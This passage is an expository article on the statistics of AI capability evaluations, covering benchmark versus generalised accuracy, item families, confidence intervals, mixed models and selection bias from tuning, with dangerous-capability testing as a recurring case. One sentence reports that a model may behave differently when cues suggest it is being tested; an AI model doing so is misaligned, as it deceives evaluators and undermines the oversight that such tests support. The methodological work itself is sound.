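# How well AI capability scores hold up on new tasks

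## What a capability score claims about tasks outside the test

A capability evaluation is a set of questions, problems or tasks, called items, used to measure what an AI system can do. The system attempts each item one or more times, and a scorer marks each attempt. The scorer may be a human expert, a second language model following a marking guide, or a program that compares answers with a key. The score is usually the share of attempts that pass.

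A capability score records how a system did on a few dozen or a few thousand test items, but readers usually use it to predict performance on tasks the system never attempted. Someone who reads that a model solved 70% of a set of programming problems wants to know how it will do on other programming problems, or on programming work generally. Whether the score supports that prediction depends on how similar the new tasks are to the test items and on how the test items were chosen.

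In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the test items represent skills that could enable serious harm. The evaluator starts from a harm, such as the theft of patient records from a hospital's network, and works out which skills it requires: finding a flaw in exposed software, writing code that exploits the flaw, and moving from the first machine to the others. She then picks items to represent those skills, such as small practice networks with planted flaws. A developer or regulator sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a decision or safeguard follows. If the threshold is 75% and the model scores 70%, different results on a handful of items could change the decision. Nobody can responsibly check the result by having the model attack a real hospital.

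### One score, two questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given names to two quantities that a score might estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026 of a longer publication on the statistics of AI tests, separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate a system would have on exactly the items in the test, averaged over repeated attempts. Generalised accuracy is the expected success rate on a wider population of similar items, of which the test items are supposed to be a sample. If $p_i$ is the system's chance of success in one attempt at item $i$, and the test has $n$ items, then

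$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{generalised accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[p_i],$$

where the expectation on the right runs over the whole population of items.

In a hypothetical test, a system makes ten attempts to find the one security flaw in each of ten short programs. It finds the flaw every time in seven of the programs and never in the other three, so it succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and scores 70%. As a measure of benchmark accuracy, this score is very reliable, because repeating the test on the same ten programs would give a score at or very near 70%.

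As an estimate of generalised accuracy, the same 70% has a sample size of ten programs, not a hundred attempts. Suppose the system succeeds every time on exactly 70% of all programs of this sort and fails every time on the rest. A new random sample of ten would contain exactly seven solvable programs only a little over a quarter of the time. About three times in ten, it would contain five or fewer, or nine or more. Another thousand attempts at the original ten programs would not make the estimate more precise.

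A different system that finds the flaw in seven out of ten attempts on every program also scores 70%. Its score seems to depend little on the choice of programs, but it depends a good deal on luck in the single attempt.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are both valid readings of a score. A developer checking whether last night's change broke something can compare benchmark accuracies. A buyer or regulator nearly always needs generalised accuracy, for which NIST's intervals are wider. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two and asks only that they state their choice, which many currently do not.

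### Scores as samples from a universe

The idea that a test score is a sample long predates language models. The American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues published the first article on generalisability theory in 1963, and *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) sets out its main ideas. A pupil takes one of many possible test forms, on one of many possible days, under one of many possible testers. Someone making a decision about the pupil is almost never interested in that particular form, day or tester, and many other observations would have served equally well. Cronbach called the full set of these the universe of admissible observations. Each way they vary (form, day, tester) is a facet, and the pupil's average over all acceptable observations is the universe score. Reliability is then how accurately one can infer the universe score from the observed score.

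The theory has no single correct universe. Two people may want to generalise from the same test to different universes, and the test can serve one of them well and the other badly. For an AI system instead of a pupil, the facets are items, attempts, prompts, scorers and scaffolds (the software around a model that supplies its tools and runs its steps). Benchmark accuracy holds the item facet fixed, while generalised accuracy lets it vary. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents and concludes that reliability is a joint property of the thing measured, the universe and the design of the evaluation. Calling a benchmark "reliable" is therefore incomplete without naming the universe and the evaluation design.

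One piece of the mathematics bears directly on thresholds. With items in the place of test forms, Shavelson and Webb would split the score of system $s$ on item $i$ into four parts:

$$X_{si} = \mu + a_s + b_i + e_{si}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, $a_s$ is how much better or worse than average the system is, $b_i$ is how much easier or harder than average the item is, and $e_{si}$ is the remainder, including the effect of some systems happening to suit some items. If the aim is to rank systems that all took the same $n$ items, the $b_i$ terms cancel because easy items raise every system's score equally, and the error variance is $\sigma_e^2/n$. If the aim is to place one system above or below a fixed mark, the $b_i$ terms remain, and the error variance is $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. An evaluator who happens to pick easy items can therefore push a system over the mark without changing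 the rankings. The usual evidence that a benchmark works is that it ranks models sensibly, but a benchmark that does so may still be too imprecise to show that one model has crossed a threshold, which is what a regulator has to determine.

### Four steps away from the original test

*Another run on the same items* is the shortest step. It depends on the system, the settings and the scorer staying the same. Even then, two runs differ because language models normally choose their words partly by chance. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union that works on testing methods), warns that runs differ even when the evaluator sets the randomness to zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. The company that hosts the model may also change its numerical precision or reduce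 the amount of text it can take in, and a language model used as a scorer may mark the same answer differently on different occasions. Evaluators can deal with most of these problems by running more attempts and keeping careful records.

Generalised accuracy is a model's accuracy on new items made by the same process as the test items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), gives three conditions that together justify inferring it from benchmark accuracy: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The first condition fails if the items were in the model's training data or if its developer tuned prompts against them. The second fails when items come in families, as they often do, so alike that success on one predicts success on the others. Forty such items may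 carry only as much information as eight independent ones. The third fails if the test is too short. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper points out that the inference can survive some dependence between model and test, though the margin of error may widen considerably. A wrong answer key is a separate problem because it makes the measured benchmark accuracy itself wrong.

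*Items of another kind or domain*, such as large programs instead of short ones or biology instead of programming, lie outside the sampled population, so the sampling argument does not cover them. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat generalising to such items as two further inferences, an extrapolation from one problem to other particular problems and a conceptualisation from one problem to a general ability, each with its own assumptions.

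*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains the difficulty of generalising from a test score with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so the observations alone cannot tell us which word to apply to emeralds first examined after that date. Test-makers do not invent predicates of this kind, but they face a similar problem. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. Its successes fit three descriptions equally well: "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text", and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions agree on every item in the test,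 and a thousand more items of the same kind might not distinguish them. They lead to different predictions when a client wants a memo that depends on a live search for the current law. To distinguish them, testers need to change the suspected feature deliberately, hold the rest steady, and check whether the model still succeeds.

A real task differs from any test item in its surroundings as well as its content. Reynolds traces the steps from a base model's benchmark score to a law firm's decision and distinguishes four things: the benchmark answers, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a lawyer has reviewed it, and the consequences under the firm's policy. Separate studies may support individual steps without together supporting the whole sequence. For example, a study of answers to supplied texts and a study of reviewed memos both concern "legal tasks", but neither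 provides a premise for the other.

Reynolds rejects the objection that this only repeats the old rule that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, because the rule assumes there is a chain, which is what is in doubt. This seems right, and it applies with some force to dangerous capabilities, because one team may measure a model's skill on practice networks while another studies what real intruders do. The score can overstate or understate the real threat. A practice network has a flaw planted to be found, whereas a hospital may have none within reach. But a real intruder has weeks to work and can do by hand whatever the model cannot. The International Network adds that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test.

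### Reliability, construct validity, external validity

Measurement specialists use different terms for the ways a score can fail. Reliability is whether repeating the test would give the same result, across whatever runs, items or scorers the evaluator has in mind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest, such as reasoning or skill at cyberattack. External validity is whether results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions.

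High reliability does not guarantee the other two. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to cover. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. An evaluator could test a model on every year's paper, get nearly the same score each time, and still know very little about how the model handles harder arithmetic.

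### What "capability" has to mean first

All this assumes that the evaluator knows what the score is meant to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators mostly have not stated this. Treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of what capability is, and Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state that theory before they start measuring.

Nearly every published percentage rests on the simplest theory, in which every item counts equally, each response is a true value plus random error, and capability is the average. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school tests, instead treats ability as a hidden quantity that, together with an item's difficulty, determines the chance of success. On that view, two models with equal accuracy can differ in ability if they fail on different items. Cognitive diagnostic models describe a test-taker by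 a list of skills, each mastered or not, with a rule for whether an item needs all of the listed skills or any one of them. That rule matters for a harm that needs several skills in succession, because a model can have a high average across the skills and still lack one that is essential.

Jo and Wilson do not say which theory is correct, and they doubt that any is best everywhere. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which the evaluator states what a higher score means, how the skills behind the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the test holds fixed or averages over, and whether the conclusion survives under a rival theory. They also address the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, valuable because they are quick and simple, and that a little vagueness is therefore acceptable. They answer that anyone who uses even a rough tool is making an assumption about which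 variation is noise. The objection still has some force for a developer's daily check, but very little when somebody proposes to lift or impose a safeguard based on the score.

### Items that nobody drew at random

Estimating generalised accuracy requires a defined population of tasks and a fair sample from it. A pollster can start from a register of voters, but no register exists of all cybersecurity tasks, or of all questions that require reasoning. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, describe the items in any benchmark as effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set. They found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other sampling method. Another 12.3% drew entirely on readily available datasets. Even a random sample is random only with respect to the source the test-maker drew from.

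Adding more items to a test does not correct for how the items were selected. Ten thousand items from one source give a very precise estimate of performance only on items from that source. AI researchers have nonetheless tended to rely on large numbers of items. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review that compares AI benchmarks with psychological tests, describes the working assumption that an extensive set of items will together capture all the relevant aspects of an ability.

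Jo and Wilson divide the making of an item into two stages, choosing a question and choosing its wording, so a test samples wordings as well as questions. Test-makers usually write one wording per question, and the same few people or the same software write them all, so the wordings share quirks. Language models respond systematically to phrasing and format, so the resulting errors can all push the score in the same direction, whereas with human test-takers one might hope they average out. Using several wordings per question would help, but it adds an assumption about the method used to produce them.

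The evaluator usually has a hypothetical population, made up of the items the same people would have written if they had continued with the same sources and filters. A margin of error computed for generalised accuracy applies only to that population. The evaluator can describe it by saying who wrote the items, where the material came from and which candidate items they rejected. For a dangerous-capability test, even a good description leaves a gap, because an attacker can choose the targets and methods on which the model does best rather than drawing tasks at random.

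## How much a score varies with the choice of items and attempts

Even if the test items are a random sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about, the score will differ from the generalised accuracy, because a different sample would have produced a different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. It is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator repeated the test many times, each time with a new random sample of items.

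With one attempt per item, the calculation is short. Each item yields 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. If the system's generalised accuracy is $p$, the variance of one such result is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A system that scores 70% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 64% to 76%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

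Comparing models on a fixed set of items can hide the error that comes from the choice of items. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting values. On COPA, a 100-item test, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the standard error of each copy's score was about 4 points. All ten copies were tested on the same items, so comparing their scores could not show how much the choice of items mattered.

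### Differences between items and luck on each item

The variance $p(1-p)$ has two sources. Some items are harder for the system than others, so its chance of success $p_i$ varies from item to item. Even on a single item, the system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The two sources add up:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{within items}}$$

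In the earlier flaw-finding example, the system that always solves the same 70% of programs has only between-item variance, and the system with a 70% chance on every program has only within-item variance.

If the system attempts each of the $n$ items $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{between}}{n} + \frac{\text{within}}{nK}$$

More attempts per item reduce only the within-item part of the variance, because they add no new items. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises adding attempts only until the within-item variance divided by $K$, the number of attempts per item, is small compared with the between-item variance. If the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts then cut the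 total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds.

Benchmark accuracy treats the items as fixed, so the first term disappears. Take a test of 200 items with a mean of 70%, a between-item variance of 0.12, a within-item variance of 0.09 and eight attempts per item:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{200 \times 8}} \approx 0.0075, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12}{200} + \frac{0.09}{200 \times 8}} \approx 0.026$$

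The same 1,600 results give an accuracy of 70% plus or minus 1.5 points for these 200 items, and plus or minus 5 points for items like them. An evaluator who pools the results as though they were independent gets a standard error of 1.1 points, which is wrong for both purposes. The correct standard error for generalised accuracy is the standard deviation of the 200 per-item averages divided by $\sqrt{200}$.

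Some evaluators instead lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce noise. If a model's chances of being right on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then at zero temperature it is always right where its chance was above a half and always wrong on the rest. The within-item variance falls to zero, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt is unchanged, and extra attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

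### Items that come in families

All of this assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same passage of text, or tasks that use the same software, are not. If each such family has $m$ items and the results of two items in the same family have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

If the 200 items are 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.4 within each family, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.6$, so the test is about as precise as one with 77 independent items. With one attempt per item, the standard error for generalised accuracy rises from 3.2 to 5.2 points. Extra attempts barely reduce this error. The standard errors below are in percentage points and use the same variances as before.

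| Attempts per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy, independent items | Generalised accuracy, 40 families of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

An evaluator who can add 200 items should draw them from new families rather than existing ones. With one attempt per item, the standard error is 3.7 points for 80 families of five items and 4.9 points for 40 families of ten.

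Real families vary in size, and nobody knows the correlation in advance. Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, estimate its effect from the results themselves:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \text{ in } c}(s_i-\bar{s})$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the item scores in family $c$ and that mean. When a family's scores tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the differences add up and the standard error grows. When the items are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but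 only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results by running a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics test in which each template generates many versions of one problem. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. In the ten-template tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which by the design-effect formula multiplies the standard error by 2.8. The observed ratio was higher, about 3.4, because drawing 100 templates uses up much of the pool of 250, which reduces the variation in those scores.

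On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories, the correlation between results on tasks from the same repository was typically between 0.03 and 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, a much smaller increase than the threefold one on GSM-Symbolic.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of families, because they estimate the variation between families from those in the test. Resampling whole families, the first step of a hierarchical bootstrap, has the same weakness. Qiu found that 95% intervals made this way contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. He proposes estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results or from a pilot, then multiplying the width of the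 ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for success in a single attempt. It did not work well for success within 16 attempts, where coverage on the most concentrated tests was 76% to 85%.

Sometimes nobody has labelled which items belong to the same family. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray instead group items by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and use a statistical model that allows for dependence within each group. This method presumably detects related items more easily when they read alike than when they look different but need the same trick to solve.

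### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems take the same test, the evaluator can compare them item by item. She subtracts one system's score from the other's on each item and computes the standard error of the differences. The variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

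Comparing two systems item by item reduces the error in the estimated difference between their scores if the same items are hard for both, because the covariance is then positive. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever practical, since the only extra requirement is keeping the item-level results.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated within-item variation (prediction noise) and between-item variation (data noise) for many thousands of pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, an unpaired comparison of two typical models that score near 50% can detect only differences of 11 points or more when each model makes one attempt per item. Either pairing the scores by item or averaging many attempts per item lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

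Combining pairing with averaging works because the same items tend to be difficult for all current models. Pairing therefore removes most of the variation between items, and averaging can reduce what remains, which is largely luck on individual attempts. Wang found that this luck, or prediction noise, was the larger source of variation in most paired comparisons at normal temperatures, but that variation between items was larger on one programming test at low temperature. His analysis does not account for families.

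Pairing does not help when a score is compared with a fixed threshold, because the differences between items do not cancel. Wang objects to error bars that come only from repeated runs on the same items, as on the agent test Terminal-Bench. Such error bars are valid only for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

Miller turns the same variances into a formula for the number of independent items needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

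$$n = V\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on one item when each makes $K$ attempts at it. Its first term, $\omega^2$, is the variance, across items, of the difference between their chances of success, while $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the systems' within-item variances. The values $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the rates of false alarms and missed differences the evaluator accepts. They are 1.96 for 5% false alarms and 0.84 for 20% missed differences. To detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with 5% false alarms, no within-item noise and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, the evaluator needs 969 items. Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 items. Most tests of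 AI agents have far fewer than 727 items.

### Small net gains and large changes underneath

Two versions of a model can have similar scores but differ on many individual items. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) the same 2,000 multiple-choice items from the MMLU-Pro test, with ten attempts per item. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

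Cacioli judged which items had really changed using the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. By this index, 21% of the items changed between the two Llama versions and 28% between the two Qwen versions. For Qwen, 15.3% of items improved and 12.7% got worse, and the gain in the headline score is what remained after these changes largely cancelled out. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law and better in the other three.

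The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The paper gives the number of changed Llama items as 426 in one place and 591 in another, which would be 30% of the test. The index also applies one error margin to all items. For Llama, it counts a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, but an item with a steady 50% chance of being answered correctly would shift at least that much about half the time by luck alone. However, Cacioli reports finding even more change when the margin varies with difficulty. Many of the shifts are also too large to be luck, since half of the changed Qwen items moved by at least nine answers in ten. The number of Qwen items that got worse was within the range Cacioli found by shuffling the version labels. But swapping the labels turns a gain into a loss of the same size, so this comparison is probably a better test of the balance between gains and losses than of whether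 items changed.

Although these rates are in doubt, large changes on individual items matter for new tasks because they can hide an overall gain when a test has few items. If 28% of items move by 0.77 on average, as Cacioli reports for Qwen, the paired standard error is at least 0.9 points on 2,000 items, so a gain of 2.8 points is distinguishable from chance. On a random 200 of those items, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, and the older version could easily score higher. A single attempt at each item also doesn't reliably show which items changed. In the Llama comparison, single attempts at zero temperature missed 42% of the items that the index counted as changed.

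### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation is poor when a test has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. They did so 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 items, and less often on shorter tests.

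The method breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a system passes 18 of 20 items, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it fails all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible. Tests of rare and dangerous skills often produce scores near these extremes.

An exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval doesn't rely on the bell curve. It contains every candidate accuracy at which a score as low as the observed one or lower, and a score as high or higher, would each have at least a 2.5% chance. For 0 successes in 20, it runs from 0% to 17%. Bowyer and colleagues find exact intervals wider than necessary on average. They prefer the Wilson interval, which uses the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. It runs from 0% to 16% for the same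 result. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can use a one-sided bound instead.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy seemed before the test. If all accuracies from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, then after $s$ successes in $n$ items the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+n-s)$, and cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% interval. For 0 successes in 20 items, the interval runs from 0.1% to 16%. In the main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the true accuracies came from the same distribution as the prior, which favored this method. With other distributions, it generally still did no worse than the bell-curve intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for small evaluations, mostly favors non-Bayesian methods, but argues that reporting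 no uncertainty at all is far riskier than using either kind of method.

"Exact" refers only to the binomial arithmetic, which requires that items be independent and attempted once each. Items from the same family are not independent. In the simulations with clustered items, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model with an explicit term for the families had the right coverage at every test size.

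Wang considers the argument that very small tests are acceptable if their tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. He accepts it for an extreme case. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain about the sample size, because one success shows that the model can do it. But once models succeed on some tasks, a score that ranks systems or estimates a success rate still needs enough items.

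### Mixed models

A generalised linear mixed model puts systems, items and attempts into one equation. It treats each attempt by system $s$ at item $i$ as a weighted coin toss with probability of success $p_{si}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to add effects together, so the model converts them into log-odds, which have no limits. It then writes the log-odds as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_{si}}{1-p_{si}} = \theta_s + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_b^2)$$

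Here $\theta_s$ is the ability of system $s$, and $b_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The abilities are fixed effects, so the evaluator estimates a separate value for each system. The easiness values are random effects, so the evaluator assumes they are drawn from a bell curve and estimates its spread, $\sigma_b$. The model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect. If the items come in families, the evaluator adds another random effect that all items in a family share.

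Software then finds the abilities and the spread that make the observed successes and failures most probable. To return to percentages, the evaluator averages the predicted chances of success over the items in the test for benchmark accuracy, or over the whole bell curve for generalised accuracy. She cannot convert the ability directly. With $\theta_s = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 2$, the chance of success on an item of average difficulty is 73%, but the average chance over all items is about 65%, because hard items lower the chance by more than easy ones raise it.

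Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite) in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST publication that defined benchmark and generalised accuracy. In NIST's summary of the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model and the simpler methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For generalised accuracy, simple averages had the widest intervals, averages over repeated attempts narrower ones, and the mixed model the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the standard deviation across items divided by $\sqrt{n}$ gave intervals that were too wide, because it counts differences between items even though benchmark accuracy treats the set of items as fixed.

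NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose that, in the worked example with 200 items and eight attempts, a second system with the same variances scores 73%, 3 points above the first. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the second system is clearly better on these items. For generalised accuracy, the standard error without pairing is 3.6 points, so the lead could be due to which items the test-maker happened to choose. Pairing the scores by item would reduce this standard error if the same items are hard for both systems.

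The fitted variances also show where more attempts or new questions would help most. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to check. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently than on the logic task, but their scores varied more from question to question. More attempts would therefore help less on the table problems, and new questions would help more. NIST also found only a weak relation between the writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond questions and how difficult those questions were for the models, so a test balanced by the ratings may not be balanced for the models.

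The mixed model's intervals are narrower partly because it makes extra assumptions. In its simplest form, it assumes that item easiness follows a bell curve and that an item that is easy for one system is equally easy for the rest. NIST says the method also offers some ways to check such assumptions.

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version for tests with very little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) arranges the results in levels, with attempts inside items, items inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. It then uses partial pooling, which moves estimates based on few results towards the average of their neighbours. Suppose a system passes all five items in one subdomain, while its accuracy in other subdomains averages 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If subdomain accuracies follow a Beta distribution, the pooled estimate is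 about 73% instead of 100%. If the system had passed 50 out of 50, the estimate would be about 93%. The institute recommends the approach even for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where it considers conventional methods unreliable.

Partial pooling works well if the subdomains are broadly alike, but it carries some risk in dangerous-capability tests because a system may be exceptional at one dangerous skill and mediocre at related ones. With only five items on that skill, pooling will understate the system's ability.

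### Items that are not a random sample

Every method above estimates how much items vary using only the items in the test, so no interval can account for a kind of task that the test-makers left out. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of tasks of the kinds in the test, but on only 40% of tasks of another kind that makes up a fifth of the real population. Its accuracy on the whole population is 64%. A longer test from the same sources would still give a score near 70%, with a narrower interval that is more likely to exclude 64%.

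Qiu measured an error of this sort on SWE-bench Verified, where he could compare small selections with the full set. He chose repositories with equal probability and then took tasks from each, so tasks from small repositories appeared too often. Some repositories were also left out because they had too few tasks. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the error, but this was possible only because other systems had already attempted all 500 tasks.

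## Why the best result found during tuning shrinks on a second test

The choice of test items can raise or lower a score by chance, and an evaluator who runs one test once has no reason to expect one more than the other. But if she reports a result because it is high, luck has probably helped it. That luck does not carry over when she tests the same system on new items, so the score tends to fall, which is called shrinkage.

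### Regression to the mean

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for the size of the fall to expect:

$$\text{estimated true score} = r \times \text{observed score} + (1-r) \times \text{group mean}$$

Here $r$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose a group of comparable models averages 60% on a test, their true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The reliability is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8. A model from this group that scores 75% has an estimated true score of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72%, which is also the best forecast of its score on a second, equally difficult test.

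A score of 75% can come from a weaker model that had good luck or a stronger model that had bad luck. Because the group centres on 60%, it contains more models with true scores slightly below 75% than slightly above, so good luck is the more common explanation. For low scores, bad luck is more common, so an observed 45% becomes an estimate of 48%.

On a test with a quarter as many items, the error would double to 6 points and the reliability would drop to 0.5. The same 75% would then give an estimate of 67.5%. The estimate also depends on which models are in the group. If a developer trained the new model with far more computing power than the others, their average is a poor guide to the new model's ability, and the formula will lower its score too much.

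### Picking the best of several configurations

Before the final measurement, evaluators usually try several configurations, which are combinations of prompt, tools, scaffold and settings. This is part of elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Without elicitation, the score can be too low, but reporting the best score from many configurations introduces an upward error.

Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration will score about 73.1%, 3.1 points above its true accuracy. The expected excess is 1.1 points for two configurations and 5.0 points for a hundred. Going from ten configurations to a hundred raises the excess by less than two thirds, while cutting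 the test to a quarter of its length doubles it.

If some configurations really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true accuracy and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten configurations then scores about 4.4 points above the average one. The reliability is 0.5, so by Kelley's formula half of this lead is luck, and tuning has improved true accuracy by about 2.2 points.

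Configurations normally attempt the same items, which reduces the inflation of the best score. Differences in item difficulty cancel in the comparison, so selection inflates the score only through noise that differs between configurations. On a test of 200 items with a true accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the results of any two configurations on an item have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the error variance is separate for each configuration, which leaves a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of ten then looks about 2.2 points too good, instead of the 5 expected with independent errors. The reported score still contains the shared error.

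The separate noise includes luck on individual attempts and the chance fit between a prompt and particular items. Rerunning the winner on the same items removes the bias from lucky attempts, but only fresh items also remove the bias from chance fit.

### When each result guides the next attempt

So far, the evaluator has chosen her ten configurations in advance. In practice, she often uses the first results to design the next configuration, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. She learns a little about these particular items from each result, and later configurations can build on it.

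In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger using data with nothing to learn. They gave each example 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels chosen at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small minimum in magnitude. It then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 of those attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set.

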